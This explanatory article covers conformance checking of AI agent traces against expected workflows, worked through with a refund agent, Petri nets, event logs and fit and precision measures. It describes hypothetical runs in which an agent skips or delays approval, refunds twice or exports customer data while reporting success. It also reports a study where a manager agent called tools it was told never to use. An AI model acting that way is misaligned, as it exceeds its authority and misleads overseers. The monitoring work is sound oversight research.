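# Conformance checking of AI agent traces against an expected task workflow

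## What does it mean to check an agent's trace against a workflow?

Conformance checking is a family of methods for comparing a record of what happened in a process with a model of what should have happened, and listing the differences. It comes from process mining, which studies work through the event records that computer systems keep. It was first used on business processes such as purchasing and invoicing, and researchers and software companies now apply it to AI agents.

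An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request, output by the model, that contains the name of a function and its arguments, such as the order number 4417 for a function that looks up orders. The model cannot run the function itself, so the software around it, called the agent runtime, runs it and returns the result. The model then outputs the next call, and the loop continues until it outputs a closing message.

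Suppose a shop uses such an agent for refunds and has a procedure for them:

- a: look up the order
- b: check that the order is eligible for a refund
- c: check the stock
- d: get approval
- e: issue the refund
- f: notify the customer

Steps b and c may come in either order, and the other steps must happen in alphabetical order. A reference workflow is a procedure like this, written precisely enough for a computer to test a run against it.

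In a conventional program, a developer fixes the order of the steps in code, so anyone can check that approval comes before payment by reading the code. With an agent, the procedure often exists only as instructions in the prompt. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, a study from the software company SAP, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) call prompts the de facto process definitions of such systems and treat it as normal for an agent to take different paths through similar cases. So the shop cannot tell from the prompt whether the agent got approval before it paid, and has to look at what the agent did.

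### From tool calls to an event log

*Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026), a paper on data mining for AI infrastructure, defines an agent trace as the structured entries that a session leaves behind, one for every tool call, model call, retrieval step or handoff to a human. Vu and colleagues print a fragment of a real log of this kind from their test system, a coffee shop run by four agents, one of which decides on refunds. The fragment opens with a customer's message asking for an espresso for Max. Three milliseconds later the order agent starts, and one millisecond after that the runtime calls the language model, which takes 691 milliseconds to respond. Then a tool named process_order runs for 3.7 seconds. The log keeps the arguments of that tool call, so an analyst can later reconstruct what the agent ordered and for whom.

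Process mining uses the word "trace" in nearly the same way, with one extra demand. Each event has to carry at least a case, an activity and a time. The case is the single run or task instance to which the event belongs, here one refund request. The activity is the named workflow step that the event performs. A collection of traces whose events carry these three attributes is an event log. Two refund runs that overlap in time might begin like this:

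| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| run 17 | look up order (a) | 10:02:11 |
| run 18 | look up order (a) | 10:02:12 |
| run 17 | check eligibility (b) | 10:02:14 |
| run 18 | check stock (c) | 10:02:15 |
| run 17 | check stock (c) | 10:02:16 |
| run 18 | check eligibility (b) | 10:02:18 |

Sorting the rows by case and then by time gives two traces, a b c for run 17 and a c b for run 18. The traces omit everything else in the record (arguments, durations, the model's reasoning text). Wil van der Aalst's overview of the field, *Process Mining*, calls the result a simplified event log and defines it as a multiset of activity sequences, a collection in which the same sequence can occur many times. This log is often enough to answer questions about which steps happened and in what order.

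### Where the method comes from

Research on process mining started in the late 1990s. ProM, an open-source platform for it, had 29 plug-ins when it was first released in 2004 and more than 1,500 by the time of van der Aalst's overview, when over 40 commercial tools were also on the market. The IEEE Task Force on Process Mining's *Process Mining Manifesto* divides the field into three types by how they use a process model. Discovery builds a model from an event log alone. Conformance checking compares an existing model with a log of the same process. Enhancement extends an existing model with information from the log, such as how long cases wait between two steps. Van der Aalst's overview lists six types because it counts performance analysis, comparison between logs, prediction and automatic intervention separately, but it defines conformance checking the same way.

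Auditing was a natural use for conformance checking. Companies have rules such as "a purchase order above one million euros needs two checks" or "nobody approves their own request", and an auditor with an event log can test every case, where an auditor with paper files would draw a sample. Violations tend to occur in unusual cases, and a small sample will contain mostly ordinary ones. Van der Aalst notes that some 20% of the distinct sequences in a log commonly account for 80% of the cases, and that the remaining cases often contain most of the compliance problems. In his procurement example, if the invoice often arrives before anyone has created the purchase requisition, somebody is buying before making the request.

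Hospitals have also used this method. *LLM-Orchestrated Conformance Checking in Stroke Care Without Computer-Interpretable Guidelines* (Leonardi, Montani and colleagues, 2026) compared the treatment of 463 stroke patients at an Italian hospital with 50 rules from the national guideline and reported that more than 86% of the available traces conformed. Language models extracted those traces from discharge letters, and physicians validated a random fifth of them, so the figure depends on how accurate the extraction was as well as on how closely the care followed the guideline.

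With agents, a language model performs the steps that the analyst checks. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, places this kind of checking under "agent log mining", the analysis of execution records to find abnormal behaviour, diagnose failures and assess how a run went. Comparing a log with a reference workflow changes little, because neither depends on whether a clerk or a model performed the steps.

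### The refund workflow as a Petri net

The refund procedure is almost a list, but the "either order" clause permits two sequences, a b c d e f and a c b d e f. Writing out every permitted sequence works for two unordered steps, but ten unordered checks would require 3,628,800 sequences.

A chart of boxes and arrows is shorter, but it allows sequences that the procedure does not. Most process mining tools start by drawing one, with an arrow from one activity to another wherever the second directly follows the first somewhere in the log. For the refund procedure, the chart would have arrows from a to b and from a to c, arrows both ways between b and c, and arrows from b and from c to d. It would therefore allow a b d e f, which skips the stock check (c), and a b c b c b d e f, which repeats b and c. Van der Aalst shows the same problem with a pizza-making process in which the cook may add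 three toppings in any order. The chart for that process also allows ten helpings of each topping.

Petri nets avoid this. A Petri net has two kinds of node, places (drawn as circles) and transitions (drawn as squares), and each arrow goes from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place. Transitions stand for activities. Places can hold tokens, drawn as dots, and the current distribution of tokens over the places, called the marking, represents the state of the process. These tokens are unrelated to the word fragments, also called tokens, that a language model reads and writes.

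A transition is enabled when each of its input places (those with an arrow to the transition) holds a token. An enabled transition may fire, which removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

The refund net needs six transitions and eight places: start, two places after a, one each after b, c, d and e, and end.

| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
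| a: look up order | start | p1 and p2 |
| b: check eligibility | p1 | p3 |
| c: check stock | p2 | p4 |
| d: get approval | p3 and p4 | p5 |
| e: issue refund | p5 | p6 |
| f: notify customer | p6 | end |

At first, the only token is in start, so only a is enabled. When a fires, it removes that token and puts one in each of p1 and p2. Now b and c are both enabled, and neither affects the other because each takes its token from a different place. The two checks can therefore happen in either order, but each happens exactly once, which is how a Petri net expresses concurrency. If c fires first, the tokens are in p1 and p4. Approval (d) is not yet enabled because it needs tokens in both p3 and p4, and p3 stays empty until b fires. After b fires, d merges the two tokens into one in p5, e moves it to p6, and f moves it to end.

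Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, give the definition in a form that a program can use. A Petri net is a tuple N = (P, T, F, ℓ), where P is the set of places, T the set of transitions, F the set of arrows and ℓ a function that gives each transition its activity name. For a transition t, write •t for its input places and t• for its output places. A marking M assigns to each place p a number of tokens M(p). Then t is enabled in M if M(p) > 0 for every p in •t, and firing t produces a new marking M′ with

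- M′(p) = M(p) − 1 if p is an input place of t but not an output place,
- M′(p) = M(p) + 1 if p is an output place of t but not an input place,
- M′(p) = M(p) otherwise.

Two markings have to be agreed on in advance. In the refund net the initial marking is a single token in start, and the final marking is a single token in end with every other place empty. The net accepts a trace if some series of firings leads from the initial to the final marking and the activity names along the way spell out that trace. Of all the sequences one can form from the six letters, the refund net accepts two: a b c d e f and a c b d e f. (The pizza net, with its three free toppings, accepts six.)

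Petri nets can also express choices and loops. If two transitions share an input place that holds one token, whichever fires first uses the token and disables the other. Silent transitions, which correspond to no activity and leave no event, allow a run to skip an optional step or go back and repeat a step. A working refund system would need at least one choice, since some orders will fail the eligibility check and their refunds should be declined. The net above covers only refunds that go through, so an agent that correctly declined one would deviate from it.

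### Five runs of the refund agent

Here are five traces that the refund agent could leave.

| Trace | Activities | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | a b c d e f | followed the workflow |
| T1 | a b c e f | issued the refund without approval |
| T2 | a b c e d f | issued the refund, then got approval |
| T3 | a b c d e e f | issued the refund twice |
| T4 | a b c x d e f | exported the customer's record before getting approval |

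T0 conforms, and so would a c b d e f. The other traces do not, and firing the transitions in trace order shows where each one fails. T1 and T2 fail at the same event. After a b c the tokens are in p3 and p4, but the refund needs one in p5, and only approval can put it there. The two traces are identical up to and including the refund, so someone watching the run live could tell at that point that the agent had paid too early, but not whether the approval would come late or never. In T3 the first refund uses up the token in p5, so the second cannot fire. T4 fails because the net has no transition named x, which is a call that exports the customer's record.

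Calls like x are more likely with agents than with the processes people first built these methods for. A clerk in a refund department, for example, rarely gets new kinds of actions to perform. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* observes that research on how business processes change over time mostly assumes a fixed set of activities, whereas an agent system may gain and lose tools while it is in use.

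A deviation is a difference between a trace and the reference workflow. T1 has a skipped step, T2 a moved one, T3 a repeated one and T4 an added one. A step can also be replaced, as when the agent issues store credit instead of the refund. These terms describe a trace relative to the workflow, and more than one description can fit the same trace. T2 can be described as having an approval in the wrong position, or as missing an approval before the refund and having an extra one after it. The log for T3 contains two refunds, and nothing in it indicates which is the real one.

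The words also don't measure harm. If the agent had looked at the stock twice, its trace, a b c c d e f, would have a repeated step, as T3 does, but the repeat would have cost the shop nothing.

In all five runs the agent issues a refund and then sends the customer a notification, which can be the same every time: "Your refund for order 4417 has been issued and should reach you within five working days." This message is true even in T3, where the customer will receive the money twice, so anyone who judges the agent by its closing message will count five successes.

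Checking the shop's database afterwards would reveal only some of the deviations. T3 would show up as two payments for one order, and T1 as a refund with no approval. But T2 ends with one refund and one approval, just as T0 does, and differs only in which has the earlier timestamp. The export in T4 may leave the order and payment records unchanged.

A run that skips a step can finish in the same way as one that includes it, and the coffee shop of Vu and colleagues produced a mild example. For similar orders, the agent that makes the drinks estimated the preparation time first in 13 cases and omitted the estimate in 4, and both groups of orders reached completion. The proportion means little because the cases come from a workshop in which the researchers had also induced some failures on purpose.

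Knowing that a trace fails to conform is useful, but a yes or no alone is a poor diagnosis. Van der Aalst has the same objection to single scores and considers good diagnostics much more important in practice. Leonardi and colleagues use a classification from the process mining literature that divides the techniques for producing diagnostics into three families. Token replay fires the transitions of a Petri net in the order of the trace, adds a token wherever one is missing so that the replay can continue, and reports the missing and leftover tokens. Alignment finds the complete run of the workflow closest to the trace and lists the steps where they differ. Declarative rules test the trace against separate constraints, such as "approval before refund", without needing a complete plan.

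All three compare activity names. By default, an agent runtime records function calls, model calls and error messages, so somebody has to decide which of them count as an activity such as "get approval".

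## How is an agent's raw record turned into steps that can be checked?

An analyst produces a trace such as a b c d e f by reducing a much longer record. Agent runtimes usually store a run as a set of spans. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a span as the record of one operation, with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. Each span points to its parent, the operation that led to it, so the spans form a tree with the whole run at the top.

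One run of the refund agent might produce the following sixteen spans, with times in seconds from the start. This shop has no dedicated refund tool, so the agent issues refunds by using a general-purpose tool, http_request, to send a web request to the payment provider.

| Row | Operation | Parent | Start | End | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run refund agent | none | 0.0 | 49.0 | |
| 2 | model call | 1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | |
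| 3 | tool get_order | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | a |
| 4 | model call | 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | |
| 5 | tool check_eligibility | 1 | 2.6 | 3.5 | b |
| 6 | tool get_stock | 1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | c |
| 7 | model call | 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | |
| 8 | run approval agent | 1 | 4.6 | 35.0 | |
| 9 | model call | 8 | 4.6 | 5.8 | |
| 10 | tool request_approval | 8 | 5.8 | 35.0 | d |
| 11 | model call | 1 | 35.0 | 36.2 | |
| 12 | tool http_request (timed out) | 1 | 36.2 | 46.2 | e? |
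| 13 | tool http_request | 1 | 46.2 | 46.8 | e |
| 14 | model call | 1 | 46.8 | 48.0 | |
| 15 | tool send_email | 1 | 48.0 | 48.3 | f |
| 16 | model call | 1 | 48.3 | 49.0 | |

The analyst has to add the last column, which is not in the record. Real runs tend to be longer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection in agent systems, reports tens to a few hundred spans for a typical run and 64 for a representative run of its SQL assistant. Those records also contain memory operations, messages between agents, the decisions of guardrails (filters that block unsafe inputs or actions) and structural spans that connect the other spans.

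The refund net has no transition for a model call, so replaying this record unchanged would fail immediately. Before replaying it, the analyst has to choose the case, select the events, map each event to an activity, put the events in order and mark the ones that ran in parallel. Any of these choices can cause the check to report a deviation that didn't happen or miss one that did.

### Choosing the case

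The obvious unit to treat as a case is the conversation. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has a field for a conversation identifier, but its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* call for the identifier only when it is readily available. Developers whose application manages its own chat history may have to add it themselves.

Vu and colleagues treat the whole session as the case, so every message from the user becomes an event with the same case number. They assume the user stays with the request that opened the session, and acknowledge that their framework cannot split or join cases when the topic changes. A customer can easily break this assumption by asking for refunds on orders 4417 and 4418 in one chat. The trace could then be a a b c b c d d e e f, which contains two refunds and so resembles T3, the run that paid twice. If each order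 is a case instead, the same events give two conforming traces, as long as the single notification counts for both. Treating the session as the case also splits a refund that begins in Monday's chat and ends in Tuesday's, so it looks like two unfinished refunds.

Counting the notification for both orders duplicates it, so the log has two messages when the agent sent one. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) uses the term "convergence" for this duplication and "divergence" for the mixing of unrelated behaviour, as in the session trace above. Object-centric logs avoid both by letting one event refer to several objects, here one message and two orders. *EHHN* (2026), a paper on predicting the next step of a process, defines an object's trace as the ordered sequence of events in which that object takes part. An analyst can therefore extract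 one trace for order 4417 and another for 4418 without changing the log. This only works if each event records which objects it involves. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, models each tool call as a typed event tied to explicit entities, so a refund of 4417 is distinct from a refund of 4418.

### Selecting the events

Nine of the sixteen spans can be dropped, leaving the seven tool calls. Rows 1 and 8 record only that an agent was running, and the seven model calls record that a model was producing its next output.

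Dropping the model calls is safe only if no workflow step happens inside one. If the shop puts its refund rules in the prompt, the model can check eligibility just by reading them, and the trace will lack b even though the agent did the check. Vu and colleagues name this as a limit of their approach, which treats everything inside a model call as a single unit. They think extracting finer steps from the model's reasoning text is promising but expect it to add noise. The problem extends beyond one data model. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists several things that span records do not fully capture, including the reasons for a tool call, items in memory and messages between agents.

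Handoffs to sub-agents can be counted twice. The monitoring company Honeycomb recommends that the calling agent record the handoff and the called agent record its own model and tool calls, as in rows 8 to 10. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) instead uses two spans for each handoff, one for sending and one for receiving. If handoffs count as workflow steps, the analyst has to keep only one span of each pair, or every handoff will look repeated.

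Retries are harder. In row 12 the refund request timed out after ten seconds, and the runtime sent it again. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require an error type on any tool call that ends in an error, so the analyst can find the failed attempt and drop it, leaving the trace a b c d e f. But the request that timed out may still have reached the payment provider. If it did, the customer was refunded twice and the correct trace is a b c d e e f. The analyst can tell which trace is correct only by checking the provider's records.

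Failed calls also matter when checking what the agent tried to do. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, prohibits agents from submitting certain operations directly and uses blocked attempts as evidence of violations. A filter that kept only successful calls would delete this evidence. The benchmark also separates calls the agent requested from submissions the runtime initiated, because they play different roles in checking whether the agent had the authority to act.

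### Mapping events to activities

The remaining calls need activity names, and assigning them is the main source of error. Suppose each label is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and any wrong label makes a conforming run look deviant. An agent that follows the six-step workflow perfectly will then pass with probability p⁶. For p = 0.95 that is 0.74, so the check would flag about a quarter of faultless runs. With 64 events to label, even p = 0.99 would let only 53% of faultless runs pass. In practice the errors are not independent, because a bad rule mislabels the same call in every run. This makes the mistake easier to find, but until someone finds it, the agent appears to deviate habitually.

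The simplest mapping is a table that matches each tool name to a step, with get_order as a, check_eligibility as b, and so on. Anyone can review such a table, and the record usually includes the tool names because OpenTelemetry recommends recording them. This mapping works well in Vu and colleagues' coffee shop example, where business steps have their own tools, such as process_order and check_inventory.

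It fails on row 13, where the agent calls http_request. The table has no entry for that tool because the agent can use it for almost anything. If the analyst records the call as a separate activity, y, the trace becomes a b c d y f. Compared with the expected a b c d e f, the trace appears to skip the refund and add an extra step. Both findings are false, because the agent did issue the refund, after approval, through http_request. Mapping every http_request call to e would also cause errors, since the agent might use the same tool to look up a refund's status, and each lookup would count as another refund.

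The same gap can hide a real violation. An agent that pays through http_request without asking for approval leaves the trace a b c y f. This trace contains no refund step, so it satisfies the rule "no refund without approval".

A single call can also cover several steps. An agent with command-line access can run one script that looks up the order, checks its eligibility and checks the stock. A table that matches each tool name to one activity would record only one of these steps, and the other two would look skipped, so the mapping has to split the call into three events. Conversely, if an agent needs three searches to find an order, the mapping has to merge the three calls into one event. *AgentTrails* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing agent runs, concludes that comparing exact tool names is not enough, because runs of the same task differ in tool order, repeated calls and missing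 steps.

Rules based on a call's arguments solve the http_request problem. A rule could assign to e every http_request call that submits data to an address ending in "/refunds", and leave out calls that only read data. But the record may not include the arguments such a rule needs. OpenTelemetry makes recording the arguments and results of tool calls opt-in and warns that they may contain sensitive information. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, the log can hold a short preview of the arguments, a hash of them (a fixed-length fingerprint), or neither. Equal hashes indicate that two calls had identical arguments, which helps in recognising a retry, but nobody can tell from a hash that the request was a refund.

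Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, used rules of this kind on 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system in which a language model repairs bugs in software projects. The standard prompt sets out a plan with four phases: navigate the code (N), reproduce the bug with a new test (R), patch the code (P) and validate the patch (V). Reading files counts as navigation, and editing application code counts as patching. A test that the agent has written itself counts as reproduction before the first edit to the application code and as validation after that edit.

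The mapping program counts the project's existing tests separately, as regression testing, because the standard plan does not include them. When the agent runs Python code embedded in a shell command, the program parses the code and looks for signs of a test, such as assertions or imports of testing libraries. It labels actions that fit no phase, such as checking dependencies, as "General".

In one run that Liu and colleagues print, the agent found the buggy file (N), took two steps to write and run a reproducing test (R R), edited the file (P), spent three steps on a more comprehensive test (V V V), edited the file again (P) and reran the test (V). The run becomes the nine-step sequence N R R P V V V P V.

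If an agent patches first and reproduces the bug afterwards, the timing rule labels the late test V, so the run seems to lack reproduction when the agent actually did it in the wrong place. The labels therefore depend on an assumption about the order of steps, which the check is supposed to test.

To validate the mapping, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Agreement among the two people and the program came to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99. This statistic corrects agreement for chance:

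κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed share of agreeing pairs of labels, Pₑ is the share expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. With four equally common labels, Pₑ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.99 means about 99% of the pairs agreed.

The sample was an easy one, though. It consists of the first occurrence of each phase in 20 runs for each of four models. The sample has 320 actions, or four for each of the 80 runs, so every run must have contained all four phases. It therefore excludes runs that skipped a phase, where a wrong label would do the most damage, and all later occurrences of the phases, where edits and tests alternate.

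Actions are also easier to map to a small fixed set of coding phases than to the steps of most workflows. The researchers knew the phases in advance, and the phases look different in the record, since an edit differs from a read and a test file differs from an application file. Many of the actions are code or shell commands, so a program can parse them. Because the phases are broad, a run still contains navigation if the program mislabels one of ten navigation steps. The steps of the refund workflow are narrower and most should happen once, so a single wrong label can remove an activity from the trace. Approval also has no typical form, since it can be a tool call, a click in another system or a colleague's "go ahead" in a chat.

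For events like that chat message, a language model can assign labels by meaning. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* to test customer-service agents whose tool calls they cannot see. Their model reads all the recorded conversations, writes a shared list of activities and gives each turn one label from it. A request for "your reservation code" and one for "the confirmation number" get the same label.

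This method would need several changes before it could be used for conformance checking. The model makes up its own list of activities (on average 95.8 for a banking agent and between 30.0 and 42.8 for agents in three other domains), but a conformance check needs the names in the reference workflow, so the analyst would have to supply the list a to f, with "none of these" as a further option. The labels are also based on what the agent wrote, so a reply announcing a cancellation counts as a completed cancellation whether or not one took place. Lin and colleagues evaluated the tests they generated, which gives little evidence of how accurate the labels are. A wrong label in their method leads to a badly aimed test, but in a conformance check it would produce a false deviation.

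David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, group model calls that share a system prompt, the standing instructions given to one component of an agent system. The method needs no labelling rules or configuration for each agent, but it identifies only which component was running, not which step it performed. All six of the refund agent's model calls would fall into one group.

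In the refund workflow, a tool's name is enough to identify the step if the tool has only one purpose. Calls to http_request need a rule that checks their arguments, and only free text needs a language model. Any such mapping from records to steps goes out of date as the tools and the record format change. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* proposes a benchmark that would score methods on how well they handle tools being added or removed, including tools they have never seen. According to the database company Greptime (2026), every release of the OpenTelemetry conventions from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI, and one change affected how tool-call spans are named. A mapping can therefore start to produce false deviations even though the agent behaves as before.

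### Ordering the events and marking parallel ones

*CXBench* stores its events in execution order and gives each a sequence number, so their order is unambiguous. Timestamps alone don't always determine the order. Rows 5 and 6, for example, both start at 2.6 seconds. *EHHN* breaks such ties with a fixed index for each event, so everyone who sorts the log gets the same trace, but the order of the tied events is arbitrary.

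An analyst can mark parallel steps if the record also includes end times. *Exploring LLM Features in Predictive Process Monitoring for Small-Scale Event-Logs* (2026) defines an event with a start and an end. Two events overlap if each starts before the other ends, as rows 5 and 6 do. Any span also overlaps with its parent, as row 10 does with row 8, so the analyst has to leave those pairs out.

The order of the eligibility and stock checks doesn't matter, because the refund net accepts either order. For approval and payment, the choice of timestamp can change the verdict. The approval request in row 10 was open from 5.8 to 35.0 seconds while a manager considered it. If the agent had paid at 10.0 seconds without waiting, sorting by start time would still put the approval before the refund, and the run would pass. Sorting by end time would put the refund first, as in T2. The manager must grant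 the approval before the agent sends the money, so the log should use the end time of d and the start time of e.

Two calls that ran one after the other may still have been independent, meaning they could have run in either order. *AgentTrails* points out that raw traces rarely record which call depended on which. It reconstructs some of these dependencies by finding where a later call reuses something an earlier call produced.

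### The data model of Agent Behavior Mining

The finished log has to be in a format that process mining tools can read. *An object-centric core metamodel for IoT-enhanced event logs* (2025) describes XES (eXtensible Event Stream) as the current standard and the object-centric format OCEL as its main contender. XES is an XML format built on the notions of event, case and log.

In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu and colleagues designed an event data model with six event types for recording agent runs in XES without changing the standard.

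| Event type | What it records | Where it occurs in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| prompt | a message from the user | the customer's request |
| agent_start | an agent begins its task | the start of rows 1 and 8 |
| agent_finish | an agent ends its task | the end of rows 1 and 8 |
| call_llm | a model call | rows 2, 4, 7, 9, 11, 14 and 16 |
| execute_tool | a tool call | rows 3, 5, 6, 10, 12, 13 and 15 |
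| transfer_to_agent | a handoff to another agent | just before row 8 |

Further attributes record the tool's name and arguments, the number of tokens the language model used, error messages and, where the language model provides it, the reasoning text. Most of the agent-specific attributes follow the OpenTelemetry conventions. The data model is not a formally defined extension of XES, but existing XES tools can open its logs.

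Process mining tools normally read the XES attribute concept:name as the activity. Vu and colleagues put the event type there and put a readable name, such as "[Order Agent] starts", in concept:instance. An analyst who loads the log with the usual settings will therefore find approval and payment under the same activity, execute_tool. The analyst has to use the readable name as the activity instead, which brings back the mapping problem.

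Vu and colleagues also note that when agents work concurrently, a shared session identifier may not be enough to link their events to the right case. They mention object-centric data as a possible basis for such systems once its model becomes a standard.

### Checking distributed software against its design

Engineers collected spans long before there were agents to record, to follow a request through the separate services of a large system. Anderson and Reza (2026), in *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, use these records to check whether a running system still matches its design. The designer writes the design as a trace, with some spans required and others disallowed. For each required span, the checker looks for a match in the observed trace, compares its attributes and confirms that it has the right parent or, optionally, the right ancestor. Extra spans do not count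 against a trace, so the record does not need cleaning first.

Anderson and Reza tried this on a small system with a gateway, one service and a database. The gateway could reach the database only through the service, and each request had to finish within 500 milliseconds. They built three deviations into the system and sent it 100,000 requests, of which 81,088 conformed. They report a conformance rate of 79.9%, but these counts give 81.1%. The failures came from missing required spans, slow requests and disallowed database access. Because the researchers planted the deviations and wrote design traces to match, the experiment does not show how well the method would handle unanticipated faults.

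Mapping takes little effort in such a system because each request is one case and the same code produces the same span name every time. A direct query from the gateway appears as a database span with "gateway" in its service field, and the gateway, unlike an agent, cannot take an improvised route. Matching can still miss an event that happened. The design requires a client request of at most 500 milliseconds, so when a request takes longer, the checker finds no match and treats the required operation as absent, even though the system carried it out.

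## Where does the expected workflow come from, and how strict should it be?

Anderson and Reza could write their reference from a design because engineers decide in advance how the parts of such a system should communicate. An agent often has no such design. The shop may have a refund manual, a prompt that paraphrases part of it, and a few thousand recorded runs. An analyst could build a reference workflow from any of these, and what a deviation means depends on which one the analyst uses.

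| Source of the reference | What a deviation means |
|---|---|
| a written procedure that experts turned into a model | the agent broke the organisation's procedure, or the experts misread it |
| the plan in the system prompt | the agent did not do what the prompt told it to do |
| a plan that the agent proposed and a person approved | the agent did something it had no permission for |
| one gold trace (a recorded run known to be good) | the run differs from one good run |
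| a model discovered from earlier runs | the run is unusual |

Suppose the manual requires approval for every refund, but whoever wrote the prompt left that out. T1, the run that pays without approval, then deviates from the manual but conforms to the prompt. An analyst who had only the prompt would mark T1 as conforming and not discover the omission.

An approved plan covers a single case. The agent might propose to look up order 4417, run both checks, refund the money and notify the customer, and a busy supervisor might approve the plan without noticing that the approval step is missing. A run that follows this plan would pass a conformance check against it but still break the shop's procedure.

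Specialists have traditionally turned written procedures into process models. Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, consider it often unrealistic to expect experts in a process to write formal rules for it. In their framework, the experts describe the process in ordinary language. A language model asks them about anything ambiguous and outputs rules such as "nobody can cancel a claim before someone has created it". The experts review the rules, which then guide an algorithm that builds the process model from the event log.

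The tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a language model to convert instructions in the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's task into checkable rules. Such conversions can introduce small errors. In a case from *VIGIL* (2026), the specification restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the generated rule omitted the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent for moving one appointment.

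### Too strict and too loose

Here is how five possible references would judge the refund runs. The table includes the conforming run that checks the stock first.

| Reference | a b c d e f | a c b d e f | T1: no approval | T2: late approval | T3: two refunds | T4: data export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gold trace a b c d e f | pass | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| refund net | pass | pass | flag | flag | flag | flag |
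| steps a to f required, export forbidden | pass | pass | flag | pass | pass | flag |
| approval before any refund | pass | pass | flag | flag | pass | pass |
| steps a to f, in any order and number | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | flag |

The gold trace is too strict. If the agent checks the stock first in half of its runs, comparison with the gold trace flags half of all correct runs.

The reference in the third row follows Anderson and Reza's general definition of conformance. It catches a missing approval but not a late one. The single rule in the fourth row constrains only the order that matters most, and *AgentLTL* checks agents against rules of this kind.

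Process miners call the model in the last row a flower model. It allows any of its activities at any time, so it rejects T4 only because x is not one of those activities. It also has perfect fitness, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of the recorded behaviour a reference can reproduce. High fitness to a loose model is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed the procedure.

Precision measures how loose the reference is, with a higher score when the reference allows less behaviour beyond what the log contains. One common way to calculate it is to count, at each event in the log, how many different activities come next in the log after the same preceding events and how many the reference allows next.

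precision = (sum of activities seen next) / (sum of activities allowed next)

In a log with two runs, a b c d e f and a c b d e f, both b and c occur as the next step after a, and every other point has only one next step. Each run therefore adds 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 to the numerator. The refund net allows exactly these steps, so its precision is 14/14 = 1. The flower model allows six activities before each of the twelve events, so its precision is 14/72, or 0.19. Both models have a fitness of 1.

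Precision is also an imperfect guide, because it compares the reference with what the agent did, not with what it should have done. If the agent always happened to check eligibility first, the precision of the refund net would fall to 6/7, or 0.86, although nothing is wrong with the net. Adding T1, T2 and T3 to the log raises the flower model's precision from 0.19 to 0.24, because the faulty runs contain more of the behavior it allows. A more direct test is to damage some good runs on purpose, for example by deleting the approval, and count how many the reference rejects.

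### Discovering a workflow from agent runs

Discovery is attractive because nobody has to write the workflow down. But a log misses some valid behaviour and contains some deviations, as Norouzifar and colleagues point out. If no order in the shop's log failed the eligibility check, the discovered workflow will have no path for declining a refund. If the agent skips approval in 40% of its runs, the workflow will have a path from the stock check straight to the refund, and T1 will conform to it.

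In *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025), Fournier, Limonad and David had a team of three agents calculate 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5 in 290 runs. One agent split the expression into steps, one had the arithmetic tools, and a manager had instructions to delegate the work and never call tools itself. In most runs the manager called the tools anyway. If the reference workflow were discovered from these runs, a manager that obeyed its instructions would look unusual.

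Fournier and colleagues use the discovered model to find gaps in the prompt. Wherever the runs diverge, they ask a language model whether the prompt calls for the split. After the division step, for example, sometimes the calculator agent did the next addition and sometimes the manager did. The language model found an instruction about the order of operations but none about which agent should do the addition.

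They also calculate how many runs such an analysis needs. If the agents take a branch in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it in n runs is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when n exceeds 298. Only runs that reach the split count towards n, and 122 of the 290 did, so they would have needed 418 more runs in total. That is a lot of runs for one sum with one input, and a refund agent sees a different case every time.

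*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, built state machines from twelve public datasets of agent runs. The algorithm starts with a tree in which every distinct beginning of a run is a separate state. It then merges all states that the same activity leads to and drops most transitions that occur only once in the data. Each resulting machine has one state per activity plus a start state, for a total of 7 to 43 states.

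This machine is another form of the chart of boxes and arrows from the refund example, so it would also let a run skip the stock check. It would accept a b c as well, because a run may end in any state. The algorithm removes only transitions that occur once, so two refunds without approval among thousands of runs would make that shortcut part of the workflow.

In tests, Cho and colleagues' machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps had been shuffled. They rejected between 61% and 98% of runs with a single step deleted, depending on the dataset. The lowest rate was on a telecom customer-service benchmark.

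Standard discovery algorithms produced looser models. On ten of the datasets, the Inductive Miner produced Petri nets with a fitness of about 1.00 but a precision between 0.10 and 0.46. Another algorithm merged everything into a single state, which accepts any run and so has perfect fitness.

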